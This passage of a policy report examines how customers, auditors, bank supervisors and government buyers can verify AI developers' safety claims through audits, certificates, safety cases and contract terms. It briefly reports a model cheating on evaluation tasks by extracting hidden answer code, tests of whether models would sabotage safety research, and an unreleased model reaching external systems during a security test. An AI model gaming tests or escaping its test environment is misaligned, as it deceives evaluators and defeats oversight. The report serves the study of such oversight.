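AAL-3 and AAL-4 require technology that nobody has yet made work at the necessary scale. To rule out a secret training run, for instance, an auditor would have to account for how the company used its computing power, which is technically difficult. AAL-4 also requires records that the company can't alter, hardware that proves what it has run, and auditors who take sample chips apart to look for tampering. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried a system that protects both sides' secrets during a test, but only on small models that no customer uses. Brundage and colleagues guessed that AAL-3 might be possible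 in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon.

AAL-4 uses a standard of proof drawn from arms control treaty verification, and it could one day help the United States and China check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. An insurer would not need that much certainty about a model that drafts letters.

### Findings that expire

An accurate audit can be out of date within weeks if the provider changes the model or a filter. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to name the model version, the safety settings and the service it applies to, and to lapse or drop to a lower level when one of these changes materially. Auditors would examine different parts of a company at different intervals:

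- slow-changing matters, such as governance and security culture, once or twice a year;
- events such as a new release or a serious incident, when they happen;
- the behaviour of the live service, continuously and by automatic means.

Aviation regulators may similarly require an approved company that changes its operations to apply for an amended approval. AI providers change their products much more often, and nobody has agreed on how big a change should trigger a new review.

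Naming the version would let the insurer check whether the finding applies to the snapshot it uses. The automatic monitoring is essential to the proposal because, if the expiry depended on the provider reporting its own changes, an unreported update would leave the old finding in force. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a public tracker that shows each company's lead auditor and latest findings, so that customers would learn when a finding had lapsed.

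### What METR could see and publish in 2026

METR, a US non-profit that studies whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, has done some of the most detailed outside evaluations of commercial models. In June, METR (2026) reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR API access to the final model and to a version without guardrails, let it read the model's raw reasoning, and answered a questionnaire.

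METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either number reliable.

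Customers could read all of this, and the finding about cheating is useful to anyone who plans to test the model or let it work unsupervised. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, though METR says they checked it for confidential information and did not change any conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

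Readers of a system card may also assume that a named evaluator checked more than it did. In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 through an API over ten business days to assess whether the model would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR did not try to verify that Anthropic had met any threshold in its policies, or to assess whether the model was honest. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

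METR has learned more about Anthropic's claims by reviewing the company's own risk reports. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. In May METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants and too coarse a choice of answers, and had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR reached its own view partly from evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also draws on an earlier review, for which the reviewers had read five passages missing from the public version of the report it covered and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

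The miscounted answer is a small error, but it shows that delegated verification can allow an outsider to find a false statement in a provider's safety report and tell the public. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report.

Anthropic's control over these reviews loosened during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it did not remove anything. The reviewers expected new terms to govern later work. In November METR published a much deeper examination, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic had shared extensive internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought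 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Customers could read that verdict but not most of the reasons for it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust. METR also reported that much of the removed evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

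In its November work, METR had some of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but used it to answer questions about one kind of risk. The insurer would not learn from any of these reviews how often a model misleads policyholders. METR concentrates on catastrophes, and a model that is very unlikely to cause one could still misquote insurance policies every day.

### Government tests are not approvals

The UK's AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding problems that developers then fixed, which benefits every customer. Some results are public. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that the model was significantly better than its predecessors at multi-step simulated attacks. AISI also worked with Anthropic to test whether early versions of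 Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research.

Developers can refuse third-party testing. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, which caused concern in the British government. AISI did get a pre-release version of the next model, Mythos 5.2.

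A buyer should not treat a government test as an approval. The business magazine Raconteur warns buyers that AISI does not assess how a model will behave in a particular organisation or industry, and that deployers remain responsible for their own checks. AISI mostly studies threats to security. A high score on its cyberattack tests means a model is better at attacking networks, and an insurer cannot use that score to judge how well the model would handle claims for burst pipes.

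### Certificates sold to buyers

Purchasing departments are more likely to receive a certificate than an evaluator's report. Three certificates are common in sales of AI services, and they cover quite different things.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | Whether the assessor tests the model |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's system for managing AI: its policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews | No |
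| SOC 2 | Controls over security and, if the company chooses, availability, confidentiality, privacy and the processing of data | No |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent and the controls around it, including its resistance to attack, leaks of data and unreliable answers | Yes, as part of the agent |

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, a certifier checks that the company has a process for identifying and reducing the risks of its AI, and that it follows the process. The standard sets no maximum rate of misleading answers, so a company could hold the certificate while selling a poor model if it had assessed the risk and recorded its decision. Mentioning the standard without claiming certification is even weaker evidence. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach only as "informed by" standards including ISO 42001.

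Accounting firms issue SOC 2 reports. The more useful version, Type 2, covers several months and lists the controls the accountants tested, including any that failed. Customers can usually read it if they sign a confidentiality agreement. The insurer would learn, for instance, whether the provider promptly removes former employees' access to its systems. Someone who has seen the records has then verified a claim about the organisation. But Brundage and colleagues note that outside checks of dangers specific to AI, such as attacks on the model or theft of its weights, are much less developed than ordinary security audits.

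AIUC-1 comes from the AI Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance for AI agents. Testers attack the finished agent and record how it behaves, which makes AIUC-1 the only one of the three that directly examines the product's answers. It would suit an insurer that buys a complete claims system from a specialist. But the testers see the underlying model only through the agent, so they can't confirm how its developer trained or tested it. Brundage and colleagues, who include two people from the AI Underwriting Company, argue that an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model.

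### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous equipment such as nuclear plants. A safety case gives the buyer the reasoning that connects test results, like those in a system card, to a conclusion, like the one in a certificate.

For the insurer's model, the main claim might be that the model will rarely mislead policyholders when it drafts letters that an employee approves. The provider could divide this into smaller claims:

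1. The model seldom misleads people in realistic tests. The evidence is the test records.
2. The filters catch some of the remaining cases. The evidence is a trial in which testers inserted misleading answers.
3. The provider would notice if the rate rose after release. The evidence is its monitoring records and its response to past incidents.
4. All of this applies to the model the insurer receives. The evidence is the version name or hash in each set of records.

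With this layout, the insurer could see where the argument is weakest. If the tests used only short chats, the insurer could ask for results on long letters or run those tests itself. A safety case also names the assumptions it depends on, such as an unchanged set of filters, and the insurer's contract could require the provider to report when one no longer holds.

Developers write safety cases mostly for their own decisions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of one kind of training after an unreleased model reached external systems during a security test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced in November that the company had introduced safety cases. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another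 before release. A large customer could reasonably ask to read a safety case with the sensitive details removed.

Without an outside reviewer, however, even a well-organised safety case is still only an attestation by the company. Like a safety case, Anthropic's February risk report made a reasoned argument from evidence, but it needed an outside reviewer, METR, to point out how little the staff survey proved. At AAL-2, the auditor would verify most or all parts of the company's safety cases.

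### The auditor's pay: an experiment in Gujarat

The main objection to private audits is that the audited company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Accounting scandals such as Enron made this concern familiar, but the best evidence for it comes from factories in India.

In the state of Gujarat, plants that could cause serious pollution must choose and pay an outside firm to measure their emissions every year. The rules already had safeguards that look strict as written: auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report.

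Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the state's pollution regulator. Their two-year experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and changed four things for them:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
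- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900).
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system and paid their auditors about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000 rupees, so probably many auditors skipped some of them.

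When engineers repeated measurements at plants under the old system, they found that 29% of the audits had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Plants also responded to the more honest audits by cutting emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

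Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm reported more truthfully when the central fund paid it than when the plant did, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed, although they have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to audit than AI in one important way, because a second engineer can measure the same chimney with the same method. Two careful, honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model poses a low risk of catastrophe.

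In the experiment, certification and rotation, which reformers often propose, were not enough to keep auditors honest while the plants they audited paid them. This result doesn't show that AI evaluators slant their reports.

### Remedies for AI auditors

*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, states that METR accepts no compensation for its assessments, though developers give it access to models and free usage. But an evaluator can depend on a company for access as much as for money.

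METR described this pressure with unusual frankness after a pilot in February and March 2026, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it non-public information and access to their best internal models. The companies could remove confidential details from the resulting public report, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but had no right to approve it. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without the public being told. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had affected its judgement about which redactions to resist. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions.

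Brundage and colleagues list several ways to pay auditors without making them depend on the developer. The money could come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or the companies that use the models in high-stakes work. They don't yet recommend one, because there is little evidence about which works, but they wanted to see progress by the end of 2026. They also propose that:

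- lead auditors hold no shares in the companies they audit, and others on the team disclose theirs;
- people wait for a period before moving between a developer and its auditor;
- auditors publish their terms of engagement;
- a public body inspects the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, as the US has done for company accounts since Enron.

The small size of the field makes it difficult for auditors to be independent. In other industries, an auditor's independence may be in doubt once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its income. A specialist AI auditor would find it hard to stay below that share because there are so few frontier developers. Many of the people with the right skills have also worked for the developers and own shares in them.

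The Gujarat experiment suggests prioritising repeat checks and preventing companies from dismissing their auditors. An oversight body could rerun a random fifth of an auditor's tests on the same model and compare the results, which would take little work if the auditor had kept good records. Randomly assigning auditors would be hard with only a handful of qualified organisations, but giving auditors a legal right of access would have much the same effect. Anthropic could still deny AISI access to Mythos 5.1, even though AISI takes no money from the company.

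### Developers' secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what outsiders see. Auditors who work for several competitors could accidentally pass on ideas, and criminals or a hostile state could use a stolen copy of the weights. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Privacy law and export controls can also forbid a company from sharing some material with outsiders. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's November assessment because, it said, the information could speed up other developers.

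The usual reply is that companies in other industries share equally valuable secrets with accountants, security testers and potential buyers. An auditor can work on the developer's premises, on a computer that the developer monitors. The developer can also divide the audit between teams so that nobody sees everything. Secure hardware can let the auditor test the model without seeing its weights.

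Auditors need that protection too, because a developer that sees an auditor's test questions could train its next model to answer them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on the questions without the auditor's consent.

Secrecy is harder to reconcile with publication. METR considers it reasonable for a developer to check a report for trade secrets, but the developer might also label embarrassing findings confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full report while the public gets an edited one. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about what it could not see, as financial auditors can. METR's right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions is a weaker form of the same idea, and a customer could ask whether a provider's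 evaluators have that right.

### What the law requires

The EU comes closest to requiring outside examination. The safety chapter of its Code of Practice requires providers of the most capable models to have independent external evaluators test those models, including after release. Providers are exempt in some cases, most notably when they can't find a qualified evaluator, which is plausible because the field is so small. The requirement applies only to companies that sign the Code, and it covers evaluations of models, which are much narrower than an audit of the company.

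California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the news site TensorFeed. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a published claim somewhat more reliable than an answer on a customer's questionnaire. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a framework that explains how its practices fit both the Californian law and the EU Code.

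New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on developers to publish their own safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The governor signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

Developers may accept more third-party auditing. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety rules and supported two California bills: SB 813, on a system of independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. Neither had become law when OpenAI announced its support. Standards for auditors would make their reports easier to trust, but a customer benefits only if it can read the findings and they cover the model it uses.

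## Banks, government purchasers and supply contracts

Banks and the US federal government are better placed than the average customer to verify an AI developer's safety claims. US supervisors have expected banks to check their suppliers' models since long before ChatGPT, and the federal government is large enough to write its own purchasing terms. If a duty to check or the power to set terms gets a buyer better evidence, banks and the government should have it.

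### What supervisors expected of banks from 2011

Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor that keeps the formula secret. The model sorts loan applicants into bands and predicts what share of each band will fail to repay. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risks of such models. A third regulator, the FDIC, adopted it in 2017.

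A vendor's secrecy did not excuse the bank from checking. GARP (2015), a professional association for risk managers, summarised what the bank should do:

1. Require "developmental evidence" from the vendor, meaning an explanation of the model's components, design and intended use, along with test results showing that it works.
2. Make up for not seeing the code with sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how the score moves) and benchmarking (comparing the scores with another model's).
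3. Keep comparing the model's predictions with the bank's own outcomes.
4. Record and justify any changes it makes to fit the model to its business.
5. Have a plan in case the vendor withdraws the model or stops supporting it.

RiskSpan's *Validating Vendor Models* adds that a bank's validators should replicate the vendor's studies where they can and ask which data sets the vendor used to develop and test the model. It also quotes the guidance on keeping as much knowledge as possible inside the bank in case the contract ends.

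The third step is real verification, because the borrowers repay the bank and the vendor has no control over that evidence. If the vendor predicts that 2% of borrowers in a band will default, and 4% of several thousand do, the prediction was wrong for this bank. Developmental evidence is an attestation, but a detailed one that gives the validators something to test.

The insurer from the earlier sections does something similar when it replays old letters through its agent. Its evidence is less clear-cut than a bank's, because someone has to judge whether a letter is misleading, whereas a loan is either repaid or not. The fifth step is harder for the insurer to follow. A bank can keep a spare scorecard, but an insurer that has tuned its instructions and tests to one language model would have to redo much of that work to switch to another.

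### The 2026 revision leaves out generative AI

On April 17, 2026, the three regulators replaced the 2011 guidance. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the general approach but sets lower expectations for vendors.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the vendor | The bank should require it | The bank should develop an understanding of the model's design, development data and performance |
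| Testing | The vendor supplies results, and the bank adds its own tests | The bank or an outside party validates the product |
| Outcomes | The bank monitors the model using its own outcomes | The bank monitors the model and analyses outcomes |
| Loss of the vendor | The bank should have a contingency plan | The section on vendors does not mention one |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

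The revision acknowledges that banks may not receive a vendor's code, data or methods, and says the principles apply anyway. But a bank has a stronger argument with a reluctant vendor if it can show the vendor a sentence telling banks to "require" evidence than if it has been told to develop an understanding.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law that result from poor management of models.

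The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". A footnote leaves each bank to work out suitable controls from its general risk management. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that bankers will themselves have to sort out many of the problems with AI agents. A bank therefore has more detailed instructions for checking a credit score it buys than for checking a language model it uses to talk to customers.

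The exclusion makes some sense, because the guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a method built to compare predicted with actual default rates does not suit a drafted letter very well. But the principle of testing a product on the bank's own work applies to drafted letters too. The regulators said in OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, that they planned to ask for public comment soon on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

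### What examiners ask about AI

Supervisors did not stop asking questions. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported in June that they had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. According to CIMCON's *SR 26-2 Regulates Your Models, Not Your AI Agents*, a blog post by a company that sells risk-management software, examiners want to know:

- whether an AI system can reach or infer data that it should not have;
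- whether the bank can shut the system down if it behaves unexpectedly;
- whether AI vendors and their subcontractors meet the standards that apply to the bank.

A bank can test the first two on its own systems. For the third, it needs information about companies with which it may have no contract. CIMCON points out that a vendor's tool may run on another company's model, and that most banks' procedures for checking suppliers do not cover that other company.

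In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative AI and agents. The OCC calls them "Super Intelligence", following an executive order that gave that name to what US law calls artificial intelligence. The framework bases the strength of a bank's controls on how much damage a failure could do, however sophisticated the technology is. The OCC notes, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

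The OCC's framework treats vendor risk as part of assurance, the evidence that a bank's controls keep working. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that a bank may need to adapt its checks when it relies on outside or continuously updated models, and that monitoring may cover rare events as well as average performance. But the law firm stresses that the framework creates no requirements or expectations for banks. Although an examiner may ask how a bank knows that its provider has not changed the model, the framework gives the bank no new way to find out.

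State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have a similar guide. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group had published the questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

The US Treasury has released a much longer list. Its framework has about 230 control objectives, some of them on vendors, according to JD Supra's *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says the framework explicitly covers vendor transparency, document exchange, audit rights and the events that should trigger an incident response. The law firm expects examiners to adopt the framework and advises banks to have software read their vendors' documents instead of filing them as PDFs.

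Software would detect a missing document or an expired certificate faster than a person would, but, as with component lists, it would accept a false entry in the right format. A right to audit the vendor is more useful than most of the other entries if the vendor agrees to it and the bank uses it. A bank with 230 objectives to show an examiner could easily spend its time collecting documents and never audit the vendor.

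Published accounts of what banks do with language models mostly describe early steps. *Model risk in the age of generative AI* (Xiao, 2026) reported in April that banks were racing to understand the risks of multi-purpose systems. In Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks*, an adviser says small banks are "just getting their feet wet", using tools such as Copilot, Claude and ChatGPT to summarise emails and draft documents. These uses call for much less checking than an agent that moves money. The adviser wants an outside body to accredit agents, which suggests that he does not expect small banks to check them themselves.

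### When the supplier will not answer

Regulators have also proposed loosening the separate guidance on banks' dealings with all kinds of suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) compares the version in force since 2023 with a draft from September 11, 2026. Under the current guidance, regulators expect a bank to keep a list of all its outside suppliers. The guidance also sets out factors to consider when the bank negotiates contracts. The draft says a list "may be useful" and leaves out the factors.

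The draft also covers suppliers that won't share certain information or allow site visits. A bank could decide that other factors make up for the gap, which can be sensible. If a model provider won't disclose how it tests for misleading answers, for example, a bank could use the model only for internal drafts and measure the errors itself. But a bank could also decide that a well-known brand makes up for the gap, and examiners would defer to the bank's "reasonable judgment", which would give the provider one less reason to disclose its testing.

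Under draft guidance from four federal regulators, banks would remain liable for what suppliers do on their behalf in regulated activities. That gives banks a strong reason to want information from suppliers, who may have no similar reason to provide it. The guidance would be non-binding and is open for comment until December 16, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

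The regulators know that requiring banks to check their suppliers does not make the suppliers cooperate. Their other proposal of September 11 concerned core providers, the companies whose software runs banks' accounts. *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (Campbell, 2026) reported that regulators wanted closer supervision of these firms, which they said sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt due diligence. Some banks still do not get answers from core providers, even though banks have dealt with them for far longer than with AI developers and supervisors expect banks to ask questions.

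Supervising the supplier directly avoids the problem of bargaining power, because a supplier can stop dealing with a demanding customer but not with its supervisor. The EU's AI Office has a comparable power over model providers. The September proposal is about core systems and would not let US bank supervisors directly supervise suppliers of AI models.

### The US government's draft contract clause

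The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that many federal agencies can buy through. On March 6, 2026, it published a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, that its contracting officers would have to insert in every contract for AI capabilities. The draft takes its definition of American AI systems from M-25-22, a 2025 memo by the White House budget office.

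Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) lists six core obligations in the clause, the first of which is to disclose any AI system the contractor uses to do the work. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would also have covered performance standards and changes to the system. It would have overridden the seller's own commercial terms, even those the government had already accepted, a power that hardly any private customer could ask for.

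The March draft did not survive in that form. GSA first postponed it to a later update of its contracts and extended the comment period to April 3, as reported in GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On June 17 it published a narrower version about protecting government data in large language models. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists what contractors gained:

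- They would not have to include trade secrets in the documentation they owe the government.
- The government gave up a licence to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose".
- They would get written notice and a chance to fix a breach before the government could end the contract for cause.
- The clause would cap what they might have to pay for decommissioning.

The trade-secret exception matters most for verification because a developer could plausibly call its test logs, filters and training methods trade secrets, and an agency would need them to check a claim about process. Instead of dropping its demand for them, the government could insist on an inspection by someone bound to secrecy, as METR and other evaluators are.

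Even the strict version relied largely on what the contractor disclosed. An agency that is told which model is behind a product can read the system card and check the version, but it is still relying on the contractor's statement. The agency could test a performance standard itself if the contract defined the test. The federal government had meanwhile stopped requiring attestations of software security, so agencies had less other assurance to rely on.

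In *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), Venable still expects the June version of the clause to impose substantial obligations on contractors that process government data with language models. The clause remained a proposal on July 20, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). Most of the changes so far have favoured the sellers, even though the buyer was the US government.

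### Turning a safety claim into a contract term

If a provider repeats in a contract a claim from its system card, it can owe its customer money if the claim is false. The main clauses that protect the customer are warranties, indemnities and audit rights. A warranty is a promise about the product, and the customer can claim compensation if the provider breaks it. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses in certain events, such as a lawsuit by a policyholder. An audit right lets the customer, or someone it appoints, inspect the provider's records.

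The insurer's four claims would need different clauses, and some breaches would be much easier to notice than others.

| Claim | Possible clause | How the insurer might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the model name always refers to the version in the system card | Notice before any change to the weights, system prompt, filters or routing | Its monitoring shows a lasting shift, and no notice has arrived |
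| Behaviour: fewer than 1 in 200 conversations mislead the user | A warranty for an agreed set of letters and an agreed way of marking them | It runs the test |
| Process: the provider ran 4,000 conversations and had each one reviewed | A right for an independent auditor to read the logs | The auditor finds too few |
| Organisation: the provider reports serious incidents within 72 hours | Compensation for late notice | It hears about an incident from the press, a regulator or another customer |

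The second clause needs careful drafting. If the parties agree to test 2,000 letters and the true rate is exactly 1 in 200, the insurer should expect ten misleading answers, though chance might produce a few more. If it finds 20, the provider could hardly blame chance, because a result that bad would occur only about once in 300 tests. The provider might instead blame the insurer's own instructions or an out-of-date policy document. The warranty should therefore also specify the instructions, the policy documents and the model snapshot.

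A provider would have good reasons to resist a warranty covering the insurer's live work, since it controls neither the policy documents nor the staff who approve the letters. It has much less reason to refuse a warranty on statements about itself, such as how many conversations it tested or which version it is serving. If it publishes such a statement but will not put it in a contract, the customer has some evidence that the provider does not fully trust the statement.

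An indemnity works differently because the insurer does not first have to discover that a safety claim was false. If the agent rejects a valid insurance claim and the policyholder sues, the provider pays. This kind of liability had a large effect in the laboratory market run by Dulleck and colleagues. An indemnity's value depends on its wording. One that covers copyright claims would not help with a misquoted policy. If the contract limited the provider's liability to one year's fees of $200,000, and the lawsuits cost $5 million, the provider would bear 4% of the loss. A contract can also require the insurer to indemnify the provider if the insurer's use of the model leads to a claim against the provider.

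The insurer could ask for access to a shared auditor's report, and the right to rely on it in court, instead of sending its own auditor. Requiring notice of changes may offer the best value, because the insurer can use its own monitoring to check compliance cheaply.

### Why rules for one side can reduce safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how placing duties on banks, insurers and other deployers could make products less safe, even though the approach looks reasonable because deployers know how they use a model. The paper, by three researchers at Cornell and Carnegie Mellon, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026.

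They analyse a game between a provider and a company that builds a product on its model. A regulator first announces a minimum safety level for the provider, the builder or both. The two companies agree how to share the revenue. The provider then brings the model to safety level b, and the builder raises it to a final level s. Either can walk away, which leaves both with nothing. In the simplest version, their profits are:

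Provider: δrs − c₀b²

Builder: (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − b)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Because costs rise with the square of the effort, each improvement costs more than the last.

Suppose r and both costs equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. Without any rule, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, which reaches 0.5. Now suppose the regulator makes the builder alone responsible for delivering a safety level of at least 0.49. If the provider does nothing, the builder has to spend 0.49², or about 0.240, to comply. Its half of the revenue is 0.245, so it stays in business with almost no profit. The provider also receives 0.245 and spends nothing, so it earns more than the 0.188 it made without the rule. It therefore stops investing, and the product's safety falls slightly, from 0.5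 to 0.49.

| | No rule | Builder must reach 0.49 | Builder must reach 0.6 | Provider must reach 0.5 and builder 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the provider's model | 0.25 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Safety of the product | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Provider's profit | 0.188 | 0.245 | 0.297 | 0.25 |
| Builder's profit | 0.188 | 0.005 | 0 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the builder reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. A "weak" rule here is one that requires no more than the companies would have delivered without it. A stricter rule for the builder alone makes the product safer, but the provider still cuts its own effort and takes the builder's profit.

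Rules for both companies work better. In the last column, the product is twice as safe as without regulation, and both companies earn more. They could not have reached this result through an informal agreement, because the builder moves last and would save money by adding less safety than it promised. Regulation commits each company to its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for it.

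Some weak rule for the builder provably backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both companies get a share of the revenue. The range of harmful rules is narrower when the builder keeps more of the revenue. The effect also appears in a simulation in which companies choose performance as well as safety. With one provider and three builders, a rule for the builders alone made two of the three products less safe, and adding a safety minimum for the provider prevented this.

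The result depends on two assumptions that earlier sections give reason to doubt. The first is that revenue rises with safety, which requires customers to be able to see how safe a product is. In a market for lemons they can't, and companies that earned nothing from safety would invest little in it even without a weak rule, so the rule would have little investment to reduce. The second is that the builder can do whatever safety work the provider leaves out. An insurer using a closed AI model can do only part of that work.

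The regulator in the model can measure safety and penalise any shortfall. If it could only read the companies' statements, a provider might claim to have reached 0.5 while doing nothing, and the rule for both sides would have the same effect as a rule for the builder alone. If the two companies could verify each other's work, however, a contract could provide the same commitment as the regulation.

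US bank guidance is non-binding and sets no minimum level of safety, so it does not test the theory. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer says the model does not measure any existing law or show whether audits, liability or taxes would work best. He compares a downstream rule to making restaurants inspect every ingredient while suppliers have no duties, which gives suppliers a reason to relax their own checks. A regulator should therefore ask what the provider will do once its customers have to check. The EU's AI Act at least places duties on both providers and their customers.

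### What small deployers gain from large ones

A small deployer benefits when a large customer's complaint leads the provider to improve the model or filters that everyone uses. It also benefits from anything the provider publishes as a result, such as a test score labelled with the model's dated version name. It gains nothing from a confidential report, a private warranty or early notice of a change if only the largest customers receive them. A large bank may therefore negotiate well for itself without helping other customers, and even a public improvement may address risks that matter only to banks.

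Joint purchasing spreads the benefits more reliably. A clause in GSA's contracts would cover small agencies that could never have negotiated it themselves, whereas each agency has to press vendors on its own for the optional component lists. The draft guidance on banks' suppliers would let banks work through a consortium or rely on outside auditors. If 200 small banks hired one team to test a model on typical bank correspondence, each would pay a fraction of the cost, and the provider would have to respond to a fairly large customer. Each bank would still need to test the model with its own documents and instructions.

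### Insurance against AI losses

Companies that deploy AI also buy insurance against lawsuits, so insurers have a financial stake in whether a model is safe. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, partly because there were few such products to sue over in 2021. The report also found significant gaps in what standard policies cover, so a bank or insurer's existing policy may not pay for an AI agent's mistakes.

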